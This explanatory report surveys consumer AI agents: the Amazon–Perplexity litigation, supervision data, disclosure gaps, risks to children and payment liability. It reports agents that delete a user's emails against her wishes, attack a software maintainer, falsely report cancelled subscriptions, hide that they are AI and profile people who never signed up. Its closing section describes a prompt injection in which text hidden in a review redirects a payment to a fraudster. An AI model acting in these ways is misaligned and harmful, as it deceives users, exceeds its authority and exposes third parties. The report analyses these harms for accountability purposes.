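Amazon is stricter about agents that visit its own shop. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a distinctive "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies a visiting program to a website. Amazon could have used the string to recognize and block the assistant.

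Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law. Comet's users want the assistant to use their Amazon accounts, but Amazon wants to keep it out, so the dispute is about whether the user's permission is enough. A hotel guest can normally lend a friend her room key, but it is less clear that she can if the hotel has barred the friend from the building.

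In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case went on. She saw strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). The injunction required Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during the appeal.

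On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, the court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the help of Perplexity's tool, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity "accesses" its computers. The institute had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law. On the court's view, Perplexity needs no authorization of its own, so the court did not have to say whether a customer can overrule Amazon's refusal. The court also thought that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology," according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

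Retail Insight Network notes that the judges confined the ruling to the facts before them. Those facts could matter a good deal for other agents. According to the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. Muse and Dots, by contrast, work on their providers' cloud computers, so a court might more easily find that Meta is visiting Amazon than that Perplexity is.

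Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The appeal settled only the temporary order, so Amazon can still win the case.

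Amazon had begun to block Muse the evening before. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorized agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". This argument is cleverer than the one about hacking, because if customers have promised Amazon not to bring agents, they can't give Muse a permission they don't have themselves. The customer may also have broken a contract.

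Amazon also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta replies that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Many other shops allow Muse, which can buy from every store on Shopify, a platform that hosts online shops, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta Muse partners with Shopify and gets blocked by Amazon*.

Amazon says that companies whose apps buy from other businesses should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". The stationery shops would like Amazon to apply this principle to its own Buy for Me. Some inconsistency is normal for a company with interests on both sides, but Amazon is better able to refuse agents than a small shop is. It can detect an agent, block it and pay for years of litigation, whereas a small shop finds out about the agent from a strange email address.

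### How closely people supervise their agents

Incidents provide little evidence of how people normally supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. Others came from the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude, and there the researchers could see thousands of customers but only one action at a time.

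Unless users change the settings, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

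In Anthropic's interpretation, people stop checking every step and start watching for trouble. That can be a sensible way to supervise. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers warn of "approval fatigue" among people who face constant requests for approval. Someone who turns off the requests but watches the work may catch more than someone who approves every request without reading it.

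The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who had bad experiences with the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

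None of this measures over-reliance directly, because Anthropic counted approvals and interruptions, not the mistakes that users missed. A programmer who approves everything and then tests the code may be relying on the agent to the right degree. Software is unusually easy to check before anyone uses it, but the user of a personal agent has no such test for a message it has already sent to a neighbour.

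On the API, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Claude Code partly made up for this drop by asking more than twice as many clarifying questions on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments, which matters because one well-timed question would have been enough in Robb's case.

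Only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled API actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but an errand consists of many actions. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an errand of 50 actions would include at least one irreversible action about a third of the time (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33). The share of irreversible actions may well be higher for personal agents, because they spend more of their time on bookings and messages, while almost half of the sampled actions were software engineering, where earlier versions can often be restored.

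Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimate that 73% of actions had a human in the loop as an upper limit. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether some actions, such as financial trades, were real or part of a test.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and step in, rather than require them to approve every action. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but its point about fatigue is a good one. Yue's experience shows how hard that standard is to meet. She knew more about AI than almost any other user and saw the problem as it happened, but she still couldn't stop the agent from her phone.

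### What developers disclose

Buyers will often struggle to find out in advance whether an agent has a working stop button. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 tools for businesses. They looked for 45 pieces of information on each, using only public material and correspondence with the developers.

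Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that worked autonomously did not. Users of two of the browser agents, Comet and Browser Use, could not easily step in between giving an instruction and seeing the result.

Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries across the 30 agents. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. A report on the model can miss problems like the loss of Yue's emails, which happened because of how the agent managed its memory.

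Disclosure varied widely. Claude Code had public information on all eight safety items, while the products of Manus and Moonshot AI had information on one each. Large AI companies generally reported the most. Comet had the highest level of autonomy in the index and no documented outside testing.

Disclosure also matters to third parties. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Six agents were set up to look like an ordinary person using Chrome, and only seven published the stable identifiers that a website would need to recognize them. One product, ChatGPT Agent, attached a cryptographic signature to each request so that a site could verify where it came from. Such signatures would let Amazon or a small shop identify agents reliably, but would not settle whether a site has to let agents in.

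Missing information doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. A company may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing, and an agent may introduce itself as an AI even if this isn't documented. Staufer and colleagues gave the developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only four sent substantive comments. The other 26 passed up an easy opportunity to report any unpublished testing or safeguards. The index also predates Muse and Dots.

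### Harms that nobody reports

The people in these incidents were unusually able to get public attention. Robb makes videos and posts for a living, Yue holds a senior job at Meta, and Shambaugh maintains software that millions of people depend on. Stewart discovered her 4,000 listings only after seeing Chua's viral Instagram video. Someone without an audience who has the same experience may complain only to the provider or not complain at all.

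We therefore can't estimate how common a harm is from public reports. Suppose journalists find 20 cases of agents giving out home addresses. The true number would be about 200 if one victim in ten goes public, but about 200,000 if only one in ten thousand does. To estimate the risk for each user, we would also need to know how many errands the agents ran. Chua's survey has a similar problem because businesses chose whether to respond. It received 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed their products without consent, and IBTimes UK's *Amazon's AI Hypocrisy* puts the number of businesses at over 180. Nobody knows how many others Amazon listed or how many were happy with the extra sales.

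Harms that people don't notice are a bigger gap. A stranger at the door late at night is hard to miss, but an agent that pays $15 too much for a hotel room leaves a normal-looking receipt. Hardly anyone in *Project Deal* noticed the weaker model's worse terms, and a false report of a cancelled subscription, as in Liu's tests, is also easy to miss. Real cases of this kind would rarely reach a newspaper. Near misses usually go unreported too, unless they happen to a journalist, as in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*.

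Third parties are even less likely to notice. Burzio could trace her odd orders because the email addresses contained Amazon's name. If an agent looks like an ordinary customer and doesn't identify itself as an agent, the shop will blame a wrong order on a careless human, and the incident will never be counted as involving AI.

Records of even well-known incidents can be inconsistent, late or wrong. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says Yue's agent "tried" to delete her emails, while the OECD's AI-generated summary in *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says it deleted hundreds. The AI Incident Database created its entry on 18 June, almost four months after the event. The news site Ars Technica withdrew an article about the attack on Shambaugh because it contained quotes that an AI had made up.

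Providers could supply much of the missing data. They can see how many errands their agents run, how often users reverse a purchase or complain, and which messages went out without approval. Anthropic's study shows that a company can publish such statistics without exposing individual conversations. To find overpayments and unwanted disclosures, a provider would also have to check a random sample of finished errands, including those users were happy with.

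## What surveys, product tests and lawsuits show about children

Researchers, campaigners and state prosecutors have spent several years examining what chatbots tell children, but they have hardly begun to examine what agents do for children or to them. Muse and Dots are new and only for adults, so neither product's maker has a group of child users that it could openly study. General reviews of AI risk don't fill the gap. *A reflection of 2026 International AI Safety Report and Children*, from the child-centred AI group Oxford CCAI, points out that the international report treats human autonomy as a central concern but leaves "significant evidence gaps" about children.

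An agent can affect children who use it, children whose details it handles for a parent, and children it contacts on another person's behalf. Nearly all the evidence is about children as users, and nearly all of that is about chatbots.

### Teenagers and chatbots

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion, a chatbot that people talk to as a friend or a character, and that 52% used one at least a few times a month. A third of the users had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person, and about a quarter had shared personal information with one.

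The survey measured habits and did not measure harm. Its percentages don't apply to agents, which people mostly use for errands, but teenagers are probably willing to confide in agents too. An agent that a teenager confides in may also have access to the family's email.

In August 2025 Common Sense Media published a test of Meta AI, the chatbot in Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Adult testers had used accounts registered to teenagers. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* that the group rated the chatbot an "unacceptable risk to teen safety". The chatbot had responded badly in crises and tended to retain and reinforce dangerous details from earlier conversations. That October Meta announced controls that let parents turn off their teenagers' one-on-one AI chats or block particular chatbots.

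The test is over a year old, so it is weak evidence of how often today's models fail. The problem with memory is still relevant because agents remember more than chatbots do and can act on what they remember. A chatbot that recalls a teenager's extreme diet might encourage it again, and an agent with a payment card could also order diet pills.

### The suits against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The attorneys general also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Texas filed a separate suit on 23 October, Mills reports, and plaintiffs in a class action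 accuse OpenAI of collecting sensitive data from minors without their parents' consent.

These are accusations, and OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The states' complaints also concern what ChatGPT wrote, so they are weak evidence about agents. A family that sues over a conversation has to show that the words contributed to what a child did, which is hard when a child in distress has many other influences. When an agent buys something or sends a message, it leaves a record of the act, so it would be easier to prove what happened, though not necessarily who asked for it.

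Another case bears more directly on agents, although it is about social media. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health. In Mills's reading, both this judgment and the Texas suit depend on whether a company can show it meaningfully restricted minors' access, rather than just stating a policy.

### An age limit of 18

Muse and Dots are open only to people aged 18 and over, and the parental controls that Meta and OpenAI have announced are for their chatbots. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that parents can see which topics their children ask about in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations. ChatGPT has had a version for teenagers since August. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that the company automatically places users in this version if they give their age as 13 to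 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

*OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* (Ticong, 2026) notes that parents who link their account to a teenager's can manage parts of the experience but have no access to private chats. Mills lists "Quiet Hours", "Study Hours" and, since October, alerts about possible self-harm or disordered eating. These features are sensible for a chatbot, but a parent worried about an agent would want different ones, such as a spending limit, a list of people it may write to and a record of what it has done.

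The age limit depends partly on how well a company can recognize a child. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* explains that ChatGPT estimates a user's age from how long the account has existed, what time of day they are active, how they use ChatGPT and what age they have given. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems can make mistakes, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026).

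All of these signals describe the account, not the person holding the phone. A twelve-year-old who picks up a parent's phone is using an adult's account that is years old, so the signals point to an adult. If the parent has set up an agent, the child may also get access to a connected inbox and a payment card. Checking identity documents at sign-up wouldn't help, since the parent would pass. Requiring a fingerprint or face scan each time the agent asks for approval would help much more.

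Campaigners argue that the companies undermine their own age limits by making agents look like toys. The artwork for OpenAI's *Introducing dots* shows four colourful plush characters. TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* compares Muse to a customizable toy and describes the planned Muse Charm, a Tamagotchi-style keychain companion. The AI experts and campaigners interviewed for the article also object to always-on microphones, which would record anyone in the room, including children.

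Mills reports that on 30 September Josh Golin, director of the child advocacy group Fairplay, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and state attorneys general to investigate whether the companies are "deliberately trying to get kids hooked on AI agents at a young age". Fairplay was the first to raise the issue. A plush character is poor evidence of intent, because plenty of adults like plush characters too. It would be more useful to know how many children use these agents. OpenAI already estimates ages for ChatGPT and could publish an estimate for Dots.

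### Children in a parent's files

An agent can affect children who don't use it. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed Muse's internal instructions and found that Muse keeps files on its users and on people they mention, including people who don't use Muse. It updates the files every hour from chats and from the messages and emails it has read. The files cover how people met, their shared interests, their disputes and the "tensions and alliances" in the user's social group.

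TIME does not discuss children, but a parent's files would almost certainly include information about them. A parent's inbox may contain school reports, a therapist's invoices and custody arguments with the other parent. A teacher who emails a mother about her son's behaviour doesn't expect a company's software to add the incident to a running account of the family's relationships. By the standard of contextual integrity, adding it breaches the boy's privacy even if nobody outside the family sees the file.

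Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. It replied that Muse remembers what matters to its users, "including information about others that you choose to share", and that users can tell it to forget specific things. Meta also says it doesn't share the data with its advertising system or with other users' agents. Muse does pass on general lessons about what works, after removing names and other identifying details.

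Only the parent has these controls. The son can't open the file, correct it or ask Muse to forget it, and he may not know that it exists. Even when the parent asks Muse to forget something, the message in which the parent shared it can remain in the chat, and Muse is instructed not to point this out.

Nobody has shown that such a file has harmed a child. The most likely harms are leaks, and awkward moments when an agent uses a private detail in the wrong message. Meta released Muse despite similar internal concerns that the technology mismanaged its access to sensitive personal data, according to Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026).

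### Messages from someone else's agent

There is even less evidence about children whom other people's agents contact. Such contact can be innocent. A neighbour's agent might text a fifteen-year-old babysitter to change the time, or a coach's agent might write to the whole team. In OpenAI's example of a dot that rearranges volunteers' shifts, some volunteers could easily be teenagers.

Age checks don't help here because the recipient has no account to check. The agent has a name and a phone number, and unless it infers the recipient's age, it will write to a child as it would to an adult. The child may also believe that the neighbour wrote the message. If a teenager had been buying Robb's keyboard, Muse might still have sent them to a stranger's door late at night.

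### Apple, Google and Amazon

The closest precedent for a child using a parent's agent to spend the parent's money is a set of cases that the FTC brought against Apple, Google and Amazon in 2014. Children had made purchases inside mobile games without their parents' consent. The purchases ranged from 99 cents to $99.99 each, and one girl spent $2,600 in the game *Tap Pet Hotel*.

After a parent typed a password into an Apple device, a child could keep buying without it for 15 minutes, and Apple didn't tell the parent so. Google allowed 30 minutes, and Amazon at first required no password.

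In 2014 settlements, Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and Google at least $19 million. Amazon fought the case and lost in 2016. The next year Amazon and the FTC dropped their appeals, which made more than $70 million in charges eligible for refunds. The court had already rejected Amazon's proposal to repay customers in gift cards.

The principle was that a company may not bill account holders without their express, informed consent. A child's tap on the button did not count as consent, nor did a password a parent had entered a few minutes earlier for something else.

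Dots have a similar window, because they stay logged in to websites after the user's approval. OpenAI does better than Apple did on purchases, since each one needs its own approval. But an approval shows only that someone tapped "yes". If a nine-year-old tapped it, the parent has not consented, and the FTC's argument would seem to apply again.

The precedent applies only partly to AI agents. Apple, Google and Amazon each ran the store, charged the card and kept about 30% of the price, so the FTC knew whom to pursue. When an agent buys from an outside shop through a payment company's wallet, three businesses are involved, and the general rules for unauthorised payments determine which one must repay the parent. The cases also deal only with money. A refund can undo a purchase of virtual pet food, but nothing comparable can undo a message that a child has sent in a parent's name.

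### What officials and campaigners call the risks

In 2026, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published a guide for parents called *How AI is influencing new online risks for children and young people*. The guide groups risks by what AI does to children, and covers influence (AI-generated influencers who promote unhealthy comparisons), attachment (companions and toys that take the place of friends) and content (deepfakes and disturbing videos). It names harms under each of these headings, but under a further heading, agentic AI, it gives only a definition.

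Its advice to parents has the same gap. Teaching children to keep personal details out of prompts helps when a child uses a chatbot, but it can't help a child whose father's agent has already read the school's emails.

In ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (November 2025), several UN bodies, including the children's agency UNICEF, distinguish between the risks of children's direct interactions with AI and the ways AI affects children indirectly. They ask companies to limit children's exposure to harmful "content, contact, conduct or contract". The statement doesn't mention agents, but *contact* can include a message from a stranger's agent, and *contract* can include a subscription that an agent takes out at a child's request.

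The UN bodies also want companies to obtain informed consent from parents or other caregivers before collecting or processing children's data. A parent who connects an inbox to Muse has arguably consented for their own child, but can't consent for the child's classmates, whose names, birthdays and allergies are in the same inbox. Strictly applied, the rule would require Meta to ask every family, which is impractical. A more realistic rule would stop an agent from keeping details about other people's children after finishing the task.

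Fairplay starts from the product and accuses companies of using toy-like characters to make agents attractive to children. This complaint is about getting children to use agents and covers little of what the agents then do. Still, Fairplay's list is the only one of the three that names a harm from agents in particular. A tester who relied on any one of these lists would miss something important, and only the UN bodies' list has an obvious place for children who are not users.

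### Safeguards or bans?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues against keeping children away from chatbots. In ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) accepts that recent suicides and violence create a clear need for regulation. But she thinks many of the nearly 100 chatbot bills in US states copy ineffective rules for social media, such as age checks for everyone, content restrictions and blanket bans. She argues that these measures cut children off from useful tools, inconvenience adults and leave companies facing different laws in different states.

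Ambrose wants Congress to require a "child flag" in the operating systems of phones and computers. A parent could switch it on once when setting up a child's device, and the device would then signal to apps and websites that the user is under age. Services with age-restricted content would have to check for the signal and block the child. Nobody would need to upload an identity document, so chatbot companies would not collect more personal information. She also favours better parental controls, disclosure of paid content and rules for conversations about suicide.

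The child safety experts in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) say that OpenAI has to prove it can be trusted before such products get a pass. They were not replying to ITIF, but their view is a serious objection to relying on parents. A flag protects only children whose parents switch it on, and parental controls work best in families with the time and confidence to use them. If companies could enforce it, a ban would also cover children whose parents use neither.

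The in-app purchase cases suggest that Ambrose is right about agents and money. The FTC required companies to get consent for each charge and to refund charges made without it, which dealt with the harm without banning children from the games. Emotional attachment has no comparably simple remedy, so it gives a stronger reason to keep children away from agents until there is better evidence.

Muse and Dots already effectively ban minors, and a child flag could help enforce that ban on a child's own device, but not when a child borrows a parent's phone. Neither measure protects the boy whose information is in his mother's files or the babysitter who gets a text from an agent, because both control only who may use a product.

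### The new laws in New York and California

In October 2026 New York banned "unsafe" chatbot interactions with children, and California enacted 13 child safety bills. According to Mills, both states' measures require companies to disclose clearly that users are dealing with an AI, and to be able to show that they considered before release how their design choices affect vulnerable users.

Neither requirement limits what a system may buy, sign or send for a child. The duty to consider design choices might apply to a payment feature, if the law covers the product at all. The duty to disclose fits agents poorly because it protects users, and the babysitter is not the user of her neighbour's agent. Disclosure could still affect Muse, whose voice mode instructions forbid it from calling itself "AI", according to TIME.

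Whether a chatbot law covers an agent depends on the law's definitions. California's earlier law on companion chatbots, SB 243 of 2025, applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs, for instance by seeming human and keeping up a relationship over time. It exempts bots used only for certain practical purposes, such as customer service. Meta markets Muse as a productivity assistant, which seems to support an exemption. But Muse's instructions also include a direction to "strengthen your relationship" with the user and the line "You are becoming someone." A court could reasonably decide that Muse is a companion because of how it talks, and the law would then regulate its conversations but not its purchases.

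## Legal analysis of payments an agent makes

The outcome of most payment disputes depends on whether the account holder authorised the payment. That is usually easy to settle when a person has entered a card number and clicked "buy". Today's payment systems assume that a person did this, according to the documentation for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). A parent who asks an agent to arrange a birthday party for under $300 agrees to something vaguer. The parent doesn't yet know the seller or the exact price, and may be asleep when the agent pays.

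The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for US retail banks, calls such authorisation "prospective and conditional". If the agent breaks the condition, the parent can truthfully say they never agreed to the payment, but the bank can also truthfully reply that the parent gave the agent the means to make it.

Approval requests avoid this problem when they work. If Muse or Dots shows the parent a total of $480 and the parent taps "yes", the parent has authorised $480, even if carelessly. The hard cases arise when an agent pays under a standing permission or fails to ask.

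### Debit cards and bank transfers

Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978, when electronic payments were new. Regulation E applies the Act to debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the regulation with official interpretations. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it.

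An exception covers people to whom the consumer gave an "access device", meaning a card, a code or another way into the account. Suppose a man lends his sister his debit card to buy $40 of groceries, and she spends $400. He is liable for the full $400 because he gave her the card, even though she spent more than he allowed. He also remains liable for any further spending until he tells the bank that she no longer has his permission. The exception doesn't cover someone who got the card from him through fraud or robbery.

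The CFPB defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent is not one. If a court treats the agent as a tool, the consumer initiated the payment, so it can't be unauthorised. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about hacking law when it concluded that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the help of Perplexity's browser. If a court instead decides that the company behind the agent initiated the payment, the exception would probably apply, because the consumer gave that company access. Either way, the consumer would pay for the agent's mistake.

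A consumer who uses a wallet such as Link to give an agent a single-use number, instead of handing over a card, may still have provided an access device, because the term includes any "other means of access to a consumer's account". The Consumer Bankers Association calls the exception a "trap" but says it is unclear how it applies to agents. Federal regulators had issued no specific guidance when the association published its paper in January 2026.

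If a transfer does count as unauthorised, the law limits the consumer's loss. The limits below come from *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains how they work.

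| What happened | When the consumer tells the bank | The most the consumer can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or theft of a card or code | Within two business days of learning of it | $50 |
| Loss or theft of a card or code | Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the statement | $500 |
| Loss or theft of a card or code | After those 60 days | $500, plus all transfers made after the 60 days |
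| Any other unauthorised transfer | Within 60 days of the bank sending the statement | Nothing |
| Any other unauthorised transfer | After those 60 days | All transfers made after the 60 days |

Suppose a thief takes a debit card on Monday, and the owner notices at once but doesn't call the bank until Friday. The thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The owner is responsible for $50 of Tuesday's spending and all of Thursday's, a total of $650, but liability is capped at $500. The bank can charge the owner for Thursday's spending only if it shows that an earlier call would have prevented it.

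Carelessness doesn't raise these limits. Consumer Compliance Outlook explains that a bank can't hold customers liable for more because they wrote their PIN on the card. A customer who does that and has the card stolen may be better protected than one who gives an agent a clear limit of $300, because the exception applies to people who share access deliberately.

### Credit cards and UK payments

Regulation Z covers credit cards. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, and nothing if someone without authority orders online using only the card's details. The Truth in Lending Act, as published on govinfo, puts the burden of proof on the card issuer. Visa, Mastercard and the other big networks promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised payments, with some conditions.

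These limits don't help if the law regards the payment as authorised, and a cardholder is again liable for a family member or co-worker who overspends. But the fraud rule for credit cards is worded more broadly than the one for debit cards. A credit card payment counts as unauthorised if a person obtained the card by fraud or "otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud", while the CFPB's interpretation for debit cards mentions only the fraudster who obtained the access device.

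Credit card customers can also raise a complaint against the seller as a defence against the card issuer, and withhold any disputed amount they still owe. They must first try to settle the matter with the seller. In most cases, the purchase must also have cost more than $50 and taken place in their home state or within 100 miles of their home.

In the UK, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* treat a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer must report the payment without undue delay after noticing it, and within 13 months at most. The payer can lose up to £35 if the card was lost or stolen, but nothing on most online purchases unless the payer acted fraudulently. Some of these rules don't apply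 to credit cards. The Financial Conduct Authority also has expectations for payment firms.

Some of the UK rules seem well suited to agents. A payment initiation service, which starts payments from a customer's bank account, must not change the amount or the payee. Customers can also get a full refund even of a payment they authorised, if they agreed to it without an exact amount and the seller then took more than they could reasonably have expected. They have eight weeks to ask.

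### Authority without loyalty

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. An agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal has told them to do, either expressly or by implication. *The Next AI Frontier*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives an example of each. The instruction "Buy two Bon Jovi tickets" at up to $400 each gives express authority, while a request to place the regular grocery order every Sunday implies some discretion over what goes in it.

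*Apparent authority* depends on what the principal leads outsiders to believe. Suppose the parent tells the venue that a cousin will arrange everything, but privately tells the cousin to stay under $300. The cousin has no actual authority to spend $480, but the venue can hold the parent to the contract because it reasonably relied on what the parent said. The venue could not enforce the contract against the parent if the cousin had mentioned the $300 limit.

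An AI system is not a legal agent, because it is not a person. It can't agree to act for a principal, owe the principal a duty or pay damages for breaching that duty. The company that provides the system could do all three, but the Consumer Bankers Association thinks it is unclear when the law would impose an agent's duties on that company. In October 2025, DWT noted that courts had yet to apply agency law to autonomous AI systems.

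Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most states have adopted, software can still form a contract that binds its user "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what it did. The parent may therefore owe the venue money even though the software isn't legally their agent.

The user of an AI agent does not get the loyalty that a legal agent owes. An estate agent who represents a home buyer must tell the buyer about any payment from someone else and get their consent. If there is no agency relationship, the provider of an AI agent might accept payments from a hotel chain without having to do either. It could still break consumer protection law if it misled users about whose interests the agent serves.

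### A $300 limit and a $480 charge

Suppose the parent tells the agent to spend no more than $300 on the party and gives it standing permission to pay. It pays $480 with the parent's debit card.

The agent may have misread the price. Say the venue charges $240 for every ten children, and the agent books for twenty but records $240 as the total. The venue has done nothing wrong, so it can probably keep the $480, less any refund due under its cancellation policy. The bank probably owes nothing either, because the parent gave the agent access, and a parent who goes ahead with the party also benefits from the payment. Even if a court found that the agent had exceeded its authority, it is unclear whether only the extra $180 would count as unauthorised, since Regulation E classifies each transfer as a whole. Paying by credit card would make little difference, because the parent has no complaint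 against the venue.

The parent's remaining option is a claim against the agent's provider. To show that the agent was at fault, the parent would need the original instruction, the page as the agent saw it and a log of what the agent did, most of which the provider holds. Courts have not settled what a provider owes for such a mistake, and the provider's terms may require arbitration and bar class actions. Product liability law covers unreasonably dangerous products, and software that misreads a price hardly fits that description. Few people would go through arbitration over $180, so the parent will usually bear the loss unless the provider offers a refund.

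A prompt injection gives the parent a better case. Suppose a stranger has hidden instructions in a review on the venue's page, and the agent pays $480 to the stranger's fake booking company. The parent gets no benefit from this payment. What they lose depends on who, in the eyes of the law, initiated it:

- **$0** if the stranger initiated the payment through the agent without stealing the card's details, and the parent reports it within 60 days of the bank sending the statement.
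- **$50** if the agent gave the stranger the card's details, a court treats them as stolen, and the parent reports the theft within two business days of learning of it.
- **$480** if the agent or its provider initiated the payment and the exception for shared access applies.

No court has chosen between these descriptions. With a credit card, the parent could argue that the stranger initiated the transaction through fraud, which is enough even if the stranger never had the card. DWT explains that the card issuer generally refunds the customer and may then use a chargeback to recover the money from the seller's bank, and ultimately from the seller. The seller can defeat the chargeback by proving that the customer authorised the payment. If the seller was a fraudster who has disappeared, the seller's bank may bear the loss.

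The best proof that the agent was hijacked is a copy of the page with the hidden text and a log showing that the agent changed its actions after reading it. The stranger can delete the text within minutes, so the agent would have to save the page when it reads it. The bank's own records may show only a valid card and a normal login, since a hijacked agent uses both. The bank must prove that the parent authorised the payment, but it may argue that the parent did so by giving the agent access.

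The venue may also have steered the agent. For example, its booking form for a $300 party might add a host for $180 unless the customer unticks a box, and the agent might leave the box ticked. The bank's position is much the same as with the misread price, and the parent probably can't get the money back from it. But the parent may have a claim against the venue for an unfair or deceptive practice. If they used a credit card and haven't yet paid that part of the bill, they could withhold the $180, because a children's party venue is likely to be within the 100-mile limit. They couldn't do this with a debit card, because the venue would already have the money.

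It isn't settled whether a seller can deceive a customer who never saw the page. The venue will say that the box and its price were in plain view, and the parent will reply that only software viewed them. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that many laws require a business to disclose terms to the consumer but don't address whether disclosing them to the consumer's agent is enough. The parent would need a record showing that the box was ticked when the form loaded. If the agent's provider earned a commission on the extra, the parent might also have a claim against the provider, but would first have to find out about the commission.

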